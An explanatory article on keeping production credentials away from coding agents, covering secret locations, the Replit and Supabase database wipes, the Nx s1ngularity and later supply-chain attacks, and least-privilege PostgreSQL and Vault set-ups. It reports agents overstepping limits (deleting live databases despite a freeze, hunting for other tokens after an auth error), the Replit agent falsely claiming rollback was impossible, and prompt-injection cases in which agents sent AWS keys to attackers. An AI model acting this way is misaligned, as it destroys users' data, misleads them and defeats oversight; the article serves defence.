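# Keeping production credentials away from coding agents: vaults, separate deploy pipelines and least-privilege access

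## What a coding agent can reach from a developer's machine

A **coding agent** is a program that uses a language model to complete software tasks with little supervision. It reads files, runs commands and calls services. Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. A **production credential** is a password, key, token or role that lets its holder read or change a live system, such as the database behind a shop's website. Developers have always tended to accumulate such credentials on their machines, where coding agents now run too. Since July 2025, agents have several times deleted live data with credentials that nobody meant them to use.

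Most techniques for keeping production credentials away from coding agents come from older computer security, where administrators worried about careless colleagues and thieves. The practice applies to every **development environment**, meaning any laptop (the simplest case), remote host, container or virtual machine where people write code and an agent may run.

### How the agent runs

The language model usually runs on its vendor's servers. The developer installs a smaller program that sends the model the developer's request and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a shell command. The model returns a tool call, for instance a command and its arguments. The program runs the command on the developer's laptop and sends back the output, which the model uses to choose the next step. This repeats until the model indicates that it has finished.

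Each of those commands runs as an ordinary process under the developer's account, and operating systems control most access by account. When the agent opens a file, Linux or Windows checks whether the developer may open it. The new process also receives a copy of its parent's environment variables, where many programs look for passwords and tokens. It can use login sessions that the developer opened earlier. For example, if a cloud provider's command-line tool saved a token when the developer signed in that morning, the tool will use that token for the agent as well. The agent's traffic goes through the developer's network connections, including the company's private network. Servers receive its requests under the developer's name and from the developer's address, so their logs usually don't show that an agent was involved.

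Vendors put restrictions on top of this, but someone new to these tools would probably overestimate them. Anthropic documents a sandbox for Claude Code in which the operating system limits the files and internet domains that the agent's shell commands can reach. The sandbox is off by default and does not work on native Windows. It covers only shell commands, so the agent's own file-reading tool runs outside it. Even with the sandbox on, shell commands can by default read the entire computer except certain denied directories, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. Another setting withholds credential files and environment variables from sandboxed commands, but only those that someone has listed.

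Claude Code also treats the project folder as a boundary. In manual mode, it asks before its file tools go outside that folder. But Anthropic notes in its security documentation that the boundary is a permission prompt, and a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* tells staff that, by default, the agent has no file restrictions and can reach authentication keys on the computer.

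### Where the credentials lie

Most production credentials on a developer's machine are stored in a few well-known places. Paths below that begin with `~` are in the user's home folder.

| Place | Usual contents | What they open |
|---|---|---|
| `.env` files in project folders | Database addresses with user name and password; keys for payment, e-mail and other services | The database or service, often with all the rights of the application itself |
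| `~/.aws` | Access keys and saved sign-in tokens for Amazon Web Services | Whatever the matching cloud user or role may do, up to deleting servers and backups |
| `~/.ssh` | Private keys, often beside a list of the servers that accept them | A command line on those servers; often also the right to push code |
| kubeconfig (`~/.kube/config`) | Addresses and login data for Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that run packaged applications | The running applications, their settings and often their stored secrets |
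| Windows Credential Manager | Saved logins for Windows servers, shared folders and code hosting | Those systems, without a password prompt |
| Saved `.rdp` files | The address and user name for a Remote Desktop login; the password usually sits in Credential Manager | The desktop of a Windows server |
| Shell history | Past commands, with any password or token that someone typed into one | Whatever the command opened, if nobody has changed the password since |
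| Agent configuration files | Keys and database logins for the tools that the agent may call | Those tools and databases |
| Agent logs and histories | Prompts, commands and command output | Any system whose credential passed through a session |

Some of these places are encrypted. Windows encrypts what Credential Manager holds, and careful developers put passphrases on their SSH keys. This protects against someone who steals the disk, but much less against a process that runs while the developer is logged in. Windows lets programs in the same session use saved logins, and a helper program called ssh-agent holds unlocked keys in memory and signs logins for any process run by the same user.

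The items in the last two rows of the table are newer than the others. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and developers often paste the necessary keys straight into its configuration files. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 distinct secrets exposed in MCP configuration files and reported that 14% were PostgreSQL database logins. Agents must also store their own keys. Claude Code uses the macOS Keychain where it can, and on Linux it writes them to a file that only the user's account can read. Those permissions keep out other users but not the agent, which runs under the user's account. The security company Netwrix examined 14 AI tools and found that many store tokens as plain text in predictable places, according to NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes on the security of machine identities.

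In the loop described above, the output of each command goes back to the model, and the program on the laptop commonly saves the exchange in a log. If an agent prints a `.env` file while debugging, the saved log will contain a copy of any password in that file, and the copy will remain after the developer deletes the original.

The figures in circulation for how many secrets a developer's laptop holds come from GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets. *Extending our mission with developer endpoint protection*, the 2026 launch post for its laptop scanner, puts the average at 150. In *GitGuardian launches endpoint protection for laptops*, Salivio (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Eric Fourrier, as saying that private keys made up 38% of the distinct secrets and that credentials for cloud, identity and secret-management services made up another 22%. Fourrier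 also said that 40% of secrets turned up in the directories and logs of AI tools, but in the launch post the figure is around 40% of only the *high and critical* secrets.

These figures come from a vendor's beta programme for the product they are used to advertise, and neither text gives the number of laptops. Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers' machines. Do you?* warns against reading them as an estimate for developer machines in general. The average is also a poor guide to a typical machine, since some machines held thousands of secrets. By comparison, in GitGuardian's own annual report, 44% of the machines compromised in the Shai-Hulud 2 supply-chain attack held more than ten secrets and 5% held over 100, so more than half held ten or fewer. However, 59% of those machines were automated build servers rather than workstations.

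One laptop at a large European telecom company held about 2,000 secrets, according to Salivio's article. GitGuardian classed ten as critical, and seven of those still worked against production systems. An agent or a thief would need only one of the seven, and a clean-up that removed 99% of the secrets could still miss them all, since about 20 would remain.

### Three conditions for harm

A password does no damage by lying on a disk. Before an agent can harm a live system, three conditions must hold together:

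1. The agent can connect to the system's endpoint, the network address at which it accepts requests.
2. The agent can obtain a credential that the endpoint accepts.
3. The credential's **scope**, the set of actions and resources that it permits, includes the harmful action.

For example, a developer at a small bookshop might ask an agent to clear out some test orders. If the project's `.env` file still contains the address and password of the live database from an earlier debugging session, and the account can delete anything, the agent could log in and run a command that empties the orders table.

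Changing any one of the three conditions is enough to save the orders. If the database accepts connections only from the shop's web servers, the agent's attempt to connect times out. If the file holds only the password of a test database, the live database rejects the login. If the account has permission to read orders but not delete them, the login succeeds but the database refuses the delete command.

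With the read-only account in the third version, the agent can't delete orders, but it can still copy every customer's address.

The conditions apply separately to each combination of endpoint, credential and action, and a laptop may offer dozens of combinations. Suppose the bookshop does restrict connections to its database, but the developer's `~/.aws` folder holds an administrator's key. The agent cannot log in to the database, but it can ask Amazon's management service to delete the whole database server, and that service normally accepts requests from anywhere on the internet. For cloud services, the first condition is met almost by default, so the defence has to rely on the other two.

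Each condition has its own remedies. Firewalls and private networks work on the first.

An organisation can move its credentials into a **secrets vault**, a service that stores or creates credentials, releases them to authenticated callers and logs each release. Some vaults can issue a *short-lived credential*, which expires within minutes or hours, instead of a *standing credential*, which stays valid for months or until someone revokes it. But a vault gives little protection against an agent if the developer's open session is enough to retrieve the production password, because the agent shares that session. It helps more when the developer does not need the password at all. A **deploy pipeline** can remove that need for the most common task, putting new code live. It is an automated system that builds reviewed code and installs it in production, using its own identity and credentials.

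The third condition concerns **least privilege**, the principle of giving each person or program only the permissions its current task needs. Administrators have recommended it for decades but applied it unevenly, partly because a developer with too many permissions usually causes no visible trouble.

### Routes to harm

The conditions can come together in four different ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent another.

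The simplest failure is a mistaken action, in which the agent uses a credential it was meant to use but hits the wrong target. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, draws on the company's internal log of such incidents. In one, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, took the closest match by name and tried to delete it. The log also includes attempts to run migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, against a production database. In these incidents the agent guessed wrongly about what belonged to whom, or went further than the user intended, with no attacker involved and no hostile aim of its own.

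Sometimes an agent looks for another credential after a failure. In another case from the same log, an agent met an authentication error and, without asking, began to search environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. A system built to get past obstacles treats a refused login much like a missing library, as a problem to work around. In the April 2026 deletion at PocketOS, an agent likewise used an infrastructure token it had found in a file. The agent's access therefore includes every key its account can read, even if nobody gave it the production key.

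In **prompt injection**, an attacker puts instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report, and the agent follows them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, studied eight widely used coding agents and found at least one opening for this attack in each. A user can also be tricked into giving the agent an attacker's instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a controlled exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher e-mailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine collaboration. Its set-up steps included a request to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Over 25 runs, Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

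Theft changes the first of the three conditions. The attacker logs in from their own machine, so it no longer matters whether the laptop can connect to the live system. Instead, the laptop must be able to connect to the attacker, and the attacker to the live system. Blocking the first connection would have kept the key from leaving the laptop, and blocking the second would have made the stolen key harmless.

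Malicious software on the developer's machine can steal credentials without using the agent. A poisoned package or editor extension runs under the developer's account and can read the same files as the agent. The poisoned Nx packages of August 2025 stole secrets from laptops this way. Rules that restrict the agent don't restrict these programs, but removing the credential from the machine protects against both, and against the other two routes as well. Anthropic says it starts with the environment for this reason, because a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a user, the model or an attacker.

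Anthropic's list of threats also includes a model that pursues a goal of its own, though the company wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. An access limit would apply equally to this threat and the others.

### Why prompts and written rules are not enough

Developers can instead leave the credentials where they are and have a person approve each risky step, which is how Claude Code originally worked. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and concluded that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97% and adds that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

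Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment in the August article provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

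Testers with no project of their own at risk may approve requests more readily than an engineer would on a live system, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. But these caveats don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, which occurred within the same artificial setting. Users in general also rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they do object when a decision is large enough to think about.

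The automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, uses a second model to judge each consequential action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The March version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. The check is much better than no check or a tired user's review, but 17% is a high miss rate when an action could delete a live database. Anthropic still tells users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production.

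A developer may put an instruction such as "never touch production" in a file that the agent loads at the start of each session. The model then works out its next step from that instruction along with the user's request, the error messages and whatever else the agent has read. The instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, but the password remains valid and the network remains open, so the agent can still reach production if the model disregards the rule or misidentifies the system it is working on.

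The other kind is a rule that the agent's program enforces, such as a ban on `curl`, a command that sends data over the web. This is firmer, since the model cannot overlook it. But the program checks the command as written, so an agent can send the same data with a short Python script that doesn't mention `curl`. A database rejects deletions from a read-only account regardless of how the command was produced, how it is worded or who approved it.

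## Replit in 2025 and a Supabase project in 2026: database credentials in the development environment

Jason Lemkin was relying on written rules when a coding agent deleted his database in July 2025. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, and was building an app for it on Replit. Replit is an online service where users describe an application in ordinary language and an agent writes, tests and publishes it. The development environment ran on Replit's servers instead of a laptop and held the login to the app's database.

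### What the Replit agent did

Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent's standing instructions included the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tianzhou's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (2026), a post for a company that sells database access controls. SaaStr itself reports eleven warnings in capitals. Some of these may have been about a different fault, since The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's remark about them next to his complaint that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

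None of these instructions limited what the agent's database login could do. At that time a Replit app used a single database for both the development workspace and the published app, though Lemkin had assumed there were two. According to Tianzhou, the agent saw empty query results at 4:26 a.m. and ran `npm run db:push`, a script that changes a database's tables to match the structure in the project's code. The command dropped every table. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

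Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. In a post that Fortune quotes, he wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. The details are less well supported, because the record counts appear in the agent's own account, which Lemkin posted as a screenshot, and the time and the command probably come from there too. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without any record of what caused it. The Stack points out that Lemkin never published his full prompts, and it doubts that "production" is the right word for a quickly built test project. The app was not yet in commercial use, so the deletion cost Lemkin no revenue.

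Lemkin then asked about recovery, and the agent replied that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. This was false, and on July 19 Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. (Fortune writes that he recovered the data manually, which doesn't match his post.) The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad's explanation was that the agent had no access to the right internal documentation. A user who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the data by hand when a rollback would have restored it.

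### How Replit separated the databases

On July 20 Masad announced that Replit had begun automatically giving apps separate development and production databases. He also promised a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss changes without making any. SaaStr welcomed both but noted that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze. Lemkin had tried another freeze that same day and reported that the agent broke it within seconds.

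Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the current arrangement. Each app starts with a development database, and Replit normally adds a production database when the user first publishes. Code finds its database through an environment variable called `DATABASE_URL`, which points to the development database in the workspace, the command line and the agent's sessions. Only the published app receives the address and password of the production database. The agent can query production data through a read replica, a copy that follows the original with a short delay, but it cannot change that data.

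Separate development and production databases protect live data even when the agent is confused about the set-up. In a thread on Replit's forum, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user complained that the agent kept assuming that development and production shared one database, despite repeated written notes. The user found that data had been going into the development database and would not carry over to the live app. This was inconvenient, but with a single database the same confusion would have put untested changes straight into live tables.

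Replit took much longer to fix older apps than new ones. When users forked an app under the earlier system, the copy kept the original's `DATABASE_URL`, so both apps and their published versions wrote to the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's incident.

Replit's restriction also covers only databases that Replit manages. A user can store the address of an outside database among the app's secrets, and the documentation gives `SUPABASE_DATABASE_URL` as an example. If that address includes an administrator's password, only the administrator account's permissions limit what the agent can do to the outside database.

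### The Supabase project in July 2026

Supabase is a hosting service for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. In late July 2026, a developer using the name Alone_Ad_3375 posted on Reddit that Claude Code had wiped a Supabase database within ten minutes of the developer first trying the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reproduces the opening lines of the post and dates the event to July 28. The developer added that older models had worked on the same project and never done this. That is weak evidence that the access was safe, because a dangerous permission may go unused for months.

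The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), in Russian. The developer was reworking pages that compared software tools. They connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and allowed it to explore the code, run commands and fix problems in the database's structure and content. The agent worked on the structure with Prisma, a toolkit that keeps a project's migrations as a series of files.

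The command `prisma migrate diff` can compare those files with the structure the developer wants. To do so, Prisma replays the files from the beginning in a scratch database, called the shadow database. The replay must start from an empty database, so Prisma first deletes whatever the shadow database contains. The agent gave the live database's address as the value of `--shadow-database-url`, so Prisma emptied the live database and then rebuilt its tables from outdated migration files.

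The reset affected all 22 tables. Nearly 130 tool records disappeared, along with 21 comparison set-ups, the user accounts and the reviews. The rebuilt structure lacked two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, because the old files had never included them. The agent then stopped and reported the damage without being asked, whereas Replit's agent had made a false claim about recovery. Backups restored only part of the data, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest from other sources.

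All of these details come from one pseudonymous developer's post and the agent messages shown in it, so the AI Incident Database uses "reportedly" in its entry. The evidence for the mechanism is much stronger. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for Prisma itself, confirms that the toolkit wipes a shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Customers of Railway, another hosting company, have lost data through the same command. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, one of them, azarapersi, described typing the command by hand and losing every table in a database with 66 applied migrations. The failure can happen without an AI agent, but an agent that runs many commands unsupervised has more chances to make the mistake.

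A permission prompt might not have helped here. To see the danger, someone reading the command would have had to know what a shadow database is and recognise the address, and the word `diff` suggests a harmless comparison. Prisma had already built a checkpoint that refuses its most destructive commands from an agent until a person consents, but such a checkpoint works only for the commands it includes. On July 17, eleven days before the incident, Prisma (2026) announced that the checkpoint now also covered `prisma db push --accept-data-loss`.

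### Why separate names are not enough

Programs usually receive a database login as a connection string, a single line of text such as this one:

```text
DATABASE_URL=postgresql://shop_owner:PASSWORD@db-live.example.net:5432/shop
```

The line contains the user name, password, server address and database name, so anyone who copies it gets all four. If the server accepts connections from the laptop and `shop_owner` has permission to delete tables, this line alone satisfies all three conditions for harm.

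The variable's name has no effect on which database a program connects to. A developer at the bookshop could put the line in a file called `.env.development`, or rename the variable `TEST_DATABASE_URL`, and every program that reads it would still connect to the live shop's database. In the second Railway case, described by bushmasterhtps in *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, a command passed `$DATABASE_URL` as the shadow database, and in that shell the variable pointed at production. The same mistake on a developer's own test server would have destroyed only test data. Madden describes an agent that dropped 87 tables when asked to add one field, again because the `.env` file pointed at production. The tool did warn about data loss, but its error message also named the flag that would override the warning.

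Labels inside the database service can mislead in the same way. During Replit's changeover, a user asked in the forum thread *Development Database?* why a database full of live customer data appeared under the heading "Development Database". Before the changeover, a reply in another thread, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, recommended keeping development and production in separate schemas, which are named groups of tables inside one database. Separate schemas prevent two tables called `orders` from colliding, but they provide no protection if the same login owns both.

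Separate servers with separate passwords are more dependable. PostgreSQL roles (its user accounts) apply to a whole server, so two databases on one server share the same administrators. With two servers, the development password doesn't work in production, and a firewall can block connections from developers' machines. This protection is lost if the production connection string remains anywhere in the development environment, including old project folders and shell histories. After one Prisma wipe, Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* recommends searching the whole repository and every local working copy for a database address that development commands could pick up.

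Replit also tells users to compare the endpoint ID, the part of the server address that begins with `ep-`, in their development and production connection strings. If the IDs match, the app may still use one shared database. Because the strings contain passwords, Replit advises users to compare them themselves and not paste them into a chat.

Prisma's latest version adds a marker to each database that records its current structure, and a migration runs only if the marker matches its expected starting point. Madden presents this as protection against a wrong connection string. It would catch many such errors, but a test database and a live database with the same structure would both pass. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a process with the password from opening its own connection, and says the real fix is to take away the credentials.

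### Test data and database roles

The safest way to fill a separate development database is with synthetic data, which a script generates without using real records. A bookshop's script might create 5,000 customers and 20,000 orders, including awkward cases such as an order with no items. But the script covers only the cases its author thought of.

Masked data starts from a real copy and replaces whatever identifies a person. An administrator or an automated job restores a backup to a temporary server inside the production network, masks it there, and only then exports it to the development server. The masking step could look like this:

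```sql
UPDATE customers
SET name  = 'Customer ' || id,
    email = 'customer' || id || '@example.com',
    phone = NULL;
```

The `id` values stay the same, so each order still belongs to the right customer. Free-text columns need separate treatment, because a delivery note may contain a name or a door code. The data has to be masked before it reaches the development server, or the agent may read the real values first. Running this command with the live connection string would overwrite the name and e-mail address of every real customer, so the masking job should have a login that works only on the temporary server.

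On the production server, different tasks get different roles. In PostgreSQL, only a table's owner, a member of the owning role or an all-powerful superuser can change its structure or drop it, and an administrator cannot grant those powers separately. The deploy pipeline should therefore use a role that owns the tables, and the website should use one that doesn't:

```sql
-- An administrator runs this on the production server.
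CREATE ROLE migrator LOGIN;   -- for the deploy pipeline only
CREATE ROLE shop_app LOGIN;   -- for the live website

GRANT USAGE, CREATE ON SCHEMA public TO migrator;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO shop_app;

ALTER TABLE orders OWNER TO migrator;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE ON orders TO shop_app;
```

The administrator sets the passwords separately and stores the one for `migrator` where only the pipeline can read it. If an agent obtains the website's password and runs `DROP TABLE orders`, PostgreSQL returns an error stating that the user must be the owner of the table. `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table in one step, also fails because `shop_app` lacks the required permission.

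Many small projects skip this division. The sample production connection string in Replit's documentation logs in as `neondb_owner`, and anyone who copies a string like that into another tool probably gives the tool the owner's privileges. Publishing on Replit also doesn't copy grants from development to production, so a developer who sets up restricted roles in the development database must recreate them in production.

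The website's role can still run `DELETE FROM orders`, because shops need to delete records. Tianzhou recommends a gate in front of the database that rejects any `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause, the part that limits which rows are deleted. The gate would catch the most common accident, but it would allow `DELETE FROM orders WHERE true`, which also empties the table. So the website's password doesn't belong in the development environment either.

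An agent without the production password can still cause data loss by writing a harmful migration that the pipeline then runs. On Replit, the agent changes the development database, and publishing applies the same structural changes to the live one after the user approves them. Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets the user test them on a temporary copy of production. But if the agent renames a column and the user approves the change without confirming that it is a rename, Replit drops the data in that column.

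### Bugs that appear only with live data

Developers object that some faults never show up in a test database. One order may fail because of an odd character in a customer's name, or a page may slow down only when the table holds ten million rows. Other developers want the agent to correct live data. In *Go back to unified Database*, ericgurr asked how to return to Replit's single database, because the agent could now correct errors only in the development copy.

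A full-size masked copy solves much of this problem. It has the same number of rows and the same relations between tables, so it reproduces slow queries and most broken records. But it can't reproduce a bug if masking removes the cause. If the apostrophe in "O'Brien" triggers the bug, a copy that changes the name to "Customer 4182" will work normally. A better mask might replace only the letters and keep each name's punctuation and length, though keeping more detail makes the person easier to identify.

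For the remaining cases, an administrator can open read access for a limited time:

```sql
CREATE ROLE debug_reader LOGIN
  VALID UNTIL '2026-12-01 18:00+00';
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO debug_reader;
GRANT SELECT (id, status, total, created_at)
  ON orders TO debug_reader;
```

This role can read four columns of one table. `SELECT *` fails because it includes columns outside the grant. After the time limit, `VALID UNTIL` blocks only new logins with the password, so a session that is already open continues until somebody closes it. The administrator should remove the role afterwards. A secrets vault can automate this by issuing a new database password on demand.

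The agent should use the role on a replica. PostgreSQL replicas reject all writes, even from an owner, and running heavy queries there puts less load on the live shop. The restricted role is still necessary because someone could change the address in the connection string from the replica to the main server. Some tools instead offer a "read-only" connection setting. The session's user can turn off PostgreSQL's version, `default_transaction_read_only`, with a single command, so it helps prevent accidental writes but is no substitute for withholding write permissions. A replica is also not a backup, because it copies deletions from the main server moments later.

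The agent doesn't need write access to help correct live data. It can find the faulty records with `debug_reader` and write a correction script, which a person reviews and the pipeline runs. This is slower than the arrangement ericgurr wanted back, and some people with a hobby project and good backups will reasonably decide that the delay isn't worth it. But restoring a backup is a poor substitute for prevention when a shop has paying customers. Replit warns that restoring a production database affects all of it and can replace newer data, so orders that arrived after the backup could be lost.

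Read access also carries risks, as Replit's default shows. Replit suggests a prompt to help users find out which database their app uses, and it asks the agent to show the five newest rows of the main production table. If that table lists a bookshop's customers, the rows contain the names and addresses of five real people. Like any other output, this data goes to the model's vendor and may stay in the agent's logs. The prompt tells the agent not to reveal secret values, but the agent can still read the rows.

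Some tables hold credentials as well as personal data. The Supabase project had one called `ApiKey`. If a table like that stores working keys in readable form, an agent with read-only access could collect them and use them on other systems, where they might allow it to delete data. Live tables also contain text written by strangers, such as reviews and support messages. An attacker could put a prompt injection in a review, which an agent might then read while looking for a bug. Granting access by column, as in the example above, keeps both the keys and the strangers' text from the agent. If the bug is in the review text itself, the developer has to let the agent read it, but can at least make sure that the session has no other credentials and no unrestricted internet access.

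## The poisoned Nx packages of August 2025: secrets stored on laptops, and what a vault changes

In both database cases, an agent destroyed data with a login stored in its own environment. Any other program the developer runs can usually read the same logins. On August 26, 2025, attackers exploited this by publishing poisoned versions of Nx, a tool for building large JavaScript projects that is installed about 6 million times a week. The malware uploaded what it stole to public GitHub repositories with "s1ngularity" in their names, and researchers named the attack after them.

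### How the packages reached laptops

Developers get Nx from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The project's deploy pipeline published new versions with a token, a long-lived credential stored among the pipeline's secrets. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* (2025), the maintainers' account, traces the theft of this token to a flaw in an automatic check on code that outsiders propose. The flaw let the attackers run commands in the project's build system, which had far more permissions than the check needed, and they used that access to steal the token.

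With the token, the attackers could publish straight to npm and skip the project's reviews. The maintainers recognised the fakes because they lacked a provenance signature, a record of which pipeline built a package. But npm installs unsigned packages too, so the missing signature did not block installation. Strumpflohner writes that the packages were available for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says just over five. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* (2025), Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor, fetched the malicious versions automatically, so some developers received them without choosing to install them.

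An npm package can run a script as soon as it is installed. The script in the poisoned Nx packages collected environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens. It then used the developer's GitHub login to create a public repository and upload everything there, so the attackers didn't need their own server.

The script also looked for three command-line agents, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to list files that might contain secrets. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using such tools for reconnaissance and theft.

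The malware's attempts to use coding agents to search for files mostly failed. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) reports that only 95 of the 366 systems where the malware tried this produced the file list. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* explains why. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and almost a quarter of Gemini's searches failed because it is limited to the project folder by default. Other agents had no working login or no credit left. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

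Wiz counted over 20,000 files that the malware uploaded after these searches, containing fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. The attack leaked more than 2,000 in total, so ordinary code must have found most of them. The agents' refusals protected very little in this attack, because the script took the tokens itself whether or not an agent complied, though GitGuardian suggests that such refusals could serve as an unintended safeguard.

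### What leaked, and how long it stayed usable

GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 public repositories, mostly for GitHub, npm, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI. About half still worked when GitGuardian tested them. Wiz counted over 1,700 users with leaked secrets. Both companies' counts leave out machines where the malware ran but could not upload anything.

GitHub deleted the repositories quickly but didn't revoke the tokens in them at first. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after the deletions, and almost 80% still worked on the evening of August 29. GitHub then revoked them in bulk, which left about 5% working.

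That delay made a second wave possible. On August 28 the attackers began using the stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. The totals may differ because GitHub was removing repositories while the two companies were counting. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in the repositories, including 11,168 that were valid. That was about 35 times the first wave's total number of secrets.

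Many employers didn't know about the theft, because the malware often uploaded stolen data to employees' own GitHub accounts, which company logs didn't cover. Wiz contacted over 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said they were hearing about it for the first time.

The Nx maintainers now publish without a stored token. A person must approve each release with a second login factor, and outside contributors can't start the pipeline without approval. These changes make another poisoned Nx release less likely, but they can't protect developers from poisoned packages published by others. To guard against those, Strumpflohner recommends keeping readable tokens out of configuration files and regularly checking which secrets are stored on a machine.

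### The thefts of 2026

On April 22, 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the command-line program for Bitwarden, a password manager. Scripts use this program to fetch passwords from a user's vault. Sophos' *Supply chain attacks hit Checkmarx and Bitwarden developer tools* reports that the attackers got in through a component of Bitwarden's build pipeline. Bitwarden (2026) says the package was on npm for 93 minutes and that it found no evidence of access to users' vault data. Palo Alto Networks' *Bitwarden CLI Impersonation Attack Steals Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports thousands of downloads, but a user who replied to Bitwarden's statement put the number at 334. The malware searched files, environment variables and cloud services that store secrets.

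heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud appeared a week later. It spreads by using stolen publishing rights to poison more packages. On May 11 it reached TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (2026) counts 172 compromised packages over two days. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* (2026) reports that the worm also adds its own start-up commands to Claude Code and VS Code so that it survives a restart.

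OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the worm infected two employees' machines and took a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could open. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by June 12. It found no sign that the attackers had reached production or used the stolen credentials. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) likewise reports that the intruders stayed within the company's GitHub environment.

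OpenAI had been rolling out a setting called `minimumReleaseAge`, which makes the installer skip package versions younger than a chosen age, but the two machines didn't have it yet. A one-day wait would have avoided both the Nx packages and the Bitwarden program, since npm no longer offered either by then. The wait would also delay urgent security fixes by a day, unless someone makes an exception.

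Mitiga's *The Take-Home Test* (2026) describes an attack that the wait would not have stopped, because there was no malware to install. Someone posing as a recruiter sent a developer a coding test. The project contained ordinary code, plus hidden instructions in files that agents read when they open a folder. The developer opened it in Cursor, which was set to run commands without asking, and asked how to start the project. The agent read an AWS key and the Kubernetes configuration, searched for other secrets and sent what it found to the attacker. This took 1 minute 51 seconds and set off no alarm on the laptop.

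The key belonged to a deploy pipeline and wasn't due to expire soon, so it still worked after the laptop was cleaned up. Mitiga sells detection of this kind of attack and doesn't name the victim, so outsiders cannot easily check the story. But each step resembles something documented elsewhere, including an Anthropic exercise in which a prompt caused AWS credentials to be sent out.

### How a vault issues a database login

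The stolen keys stayed useful because they were standing credentials. A secrets vault can replace many such credentials with logins it creates on request. HashiCorp Vault, a widely used example, can do this for PostgreSQL.

An administrator first gives Vault a database account that may create other accounts. Vault can then change that account's password to one that no person knows. Next, the administrator writes a template for the logins that Vault will create. Vault calls the template a role, though it is not a PostgreSQL role. For the bookshop's four-column debugging access, the template could look like this:

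```sh
vault write database/roles/debug-reader \
  db_name=shop \
  default_ttl=1h max_ttl=4h \
  creation_statements="
    CREATE ROLE \"{{name}}\" LOGIN
      PASSWORD '{{password}}' VALID UNTIL '{{expiration}}';
    GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO \"{{name}}\";
    GRANT SELECT (id, status, total, created_at)
      ON orders TO \"{{name}}\";"
```

Here `ttl` stands for "time to live". A login lasts one hour, and its holder can extend it to four at most. A separate policy determines who may ask for one:

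```hcl
path "database/creds/debug-reader" {
  capabilities = ["read"]
}
```

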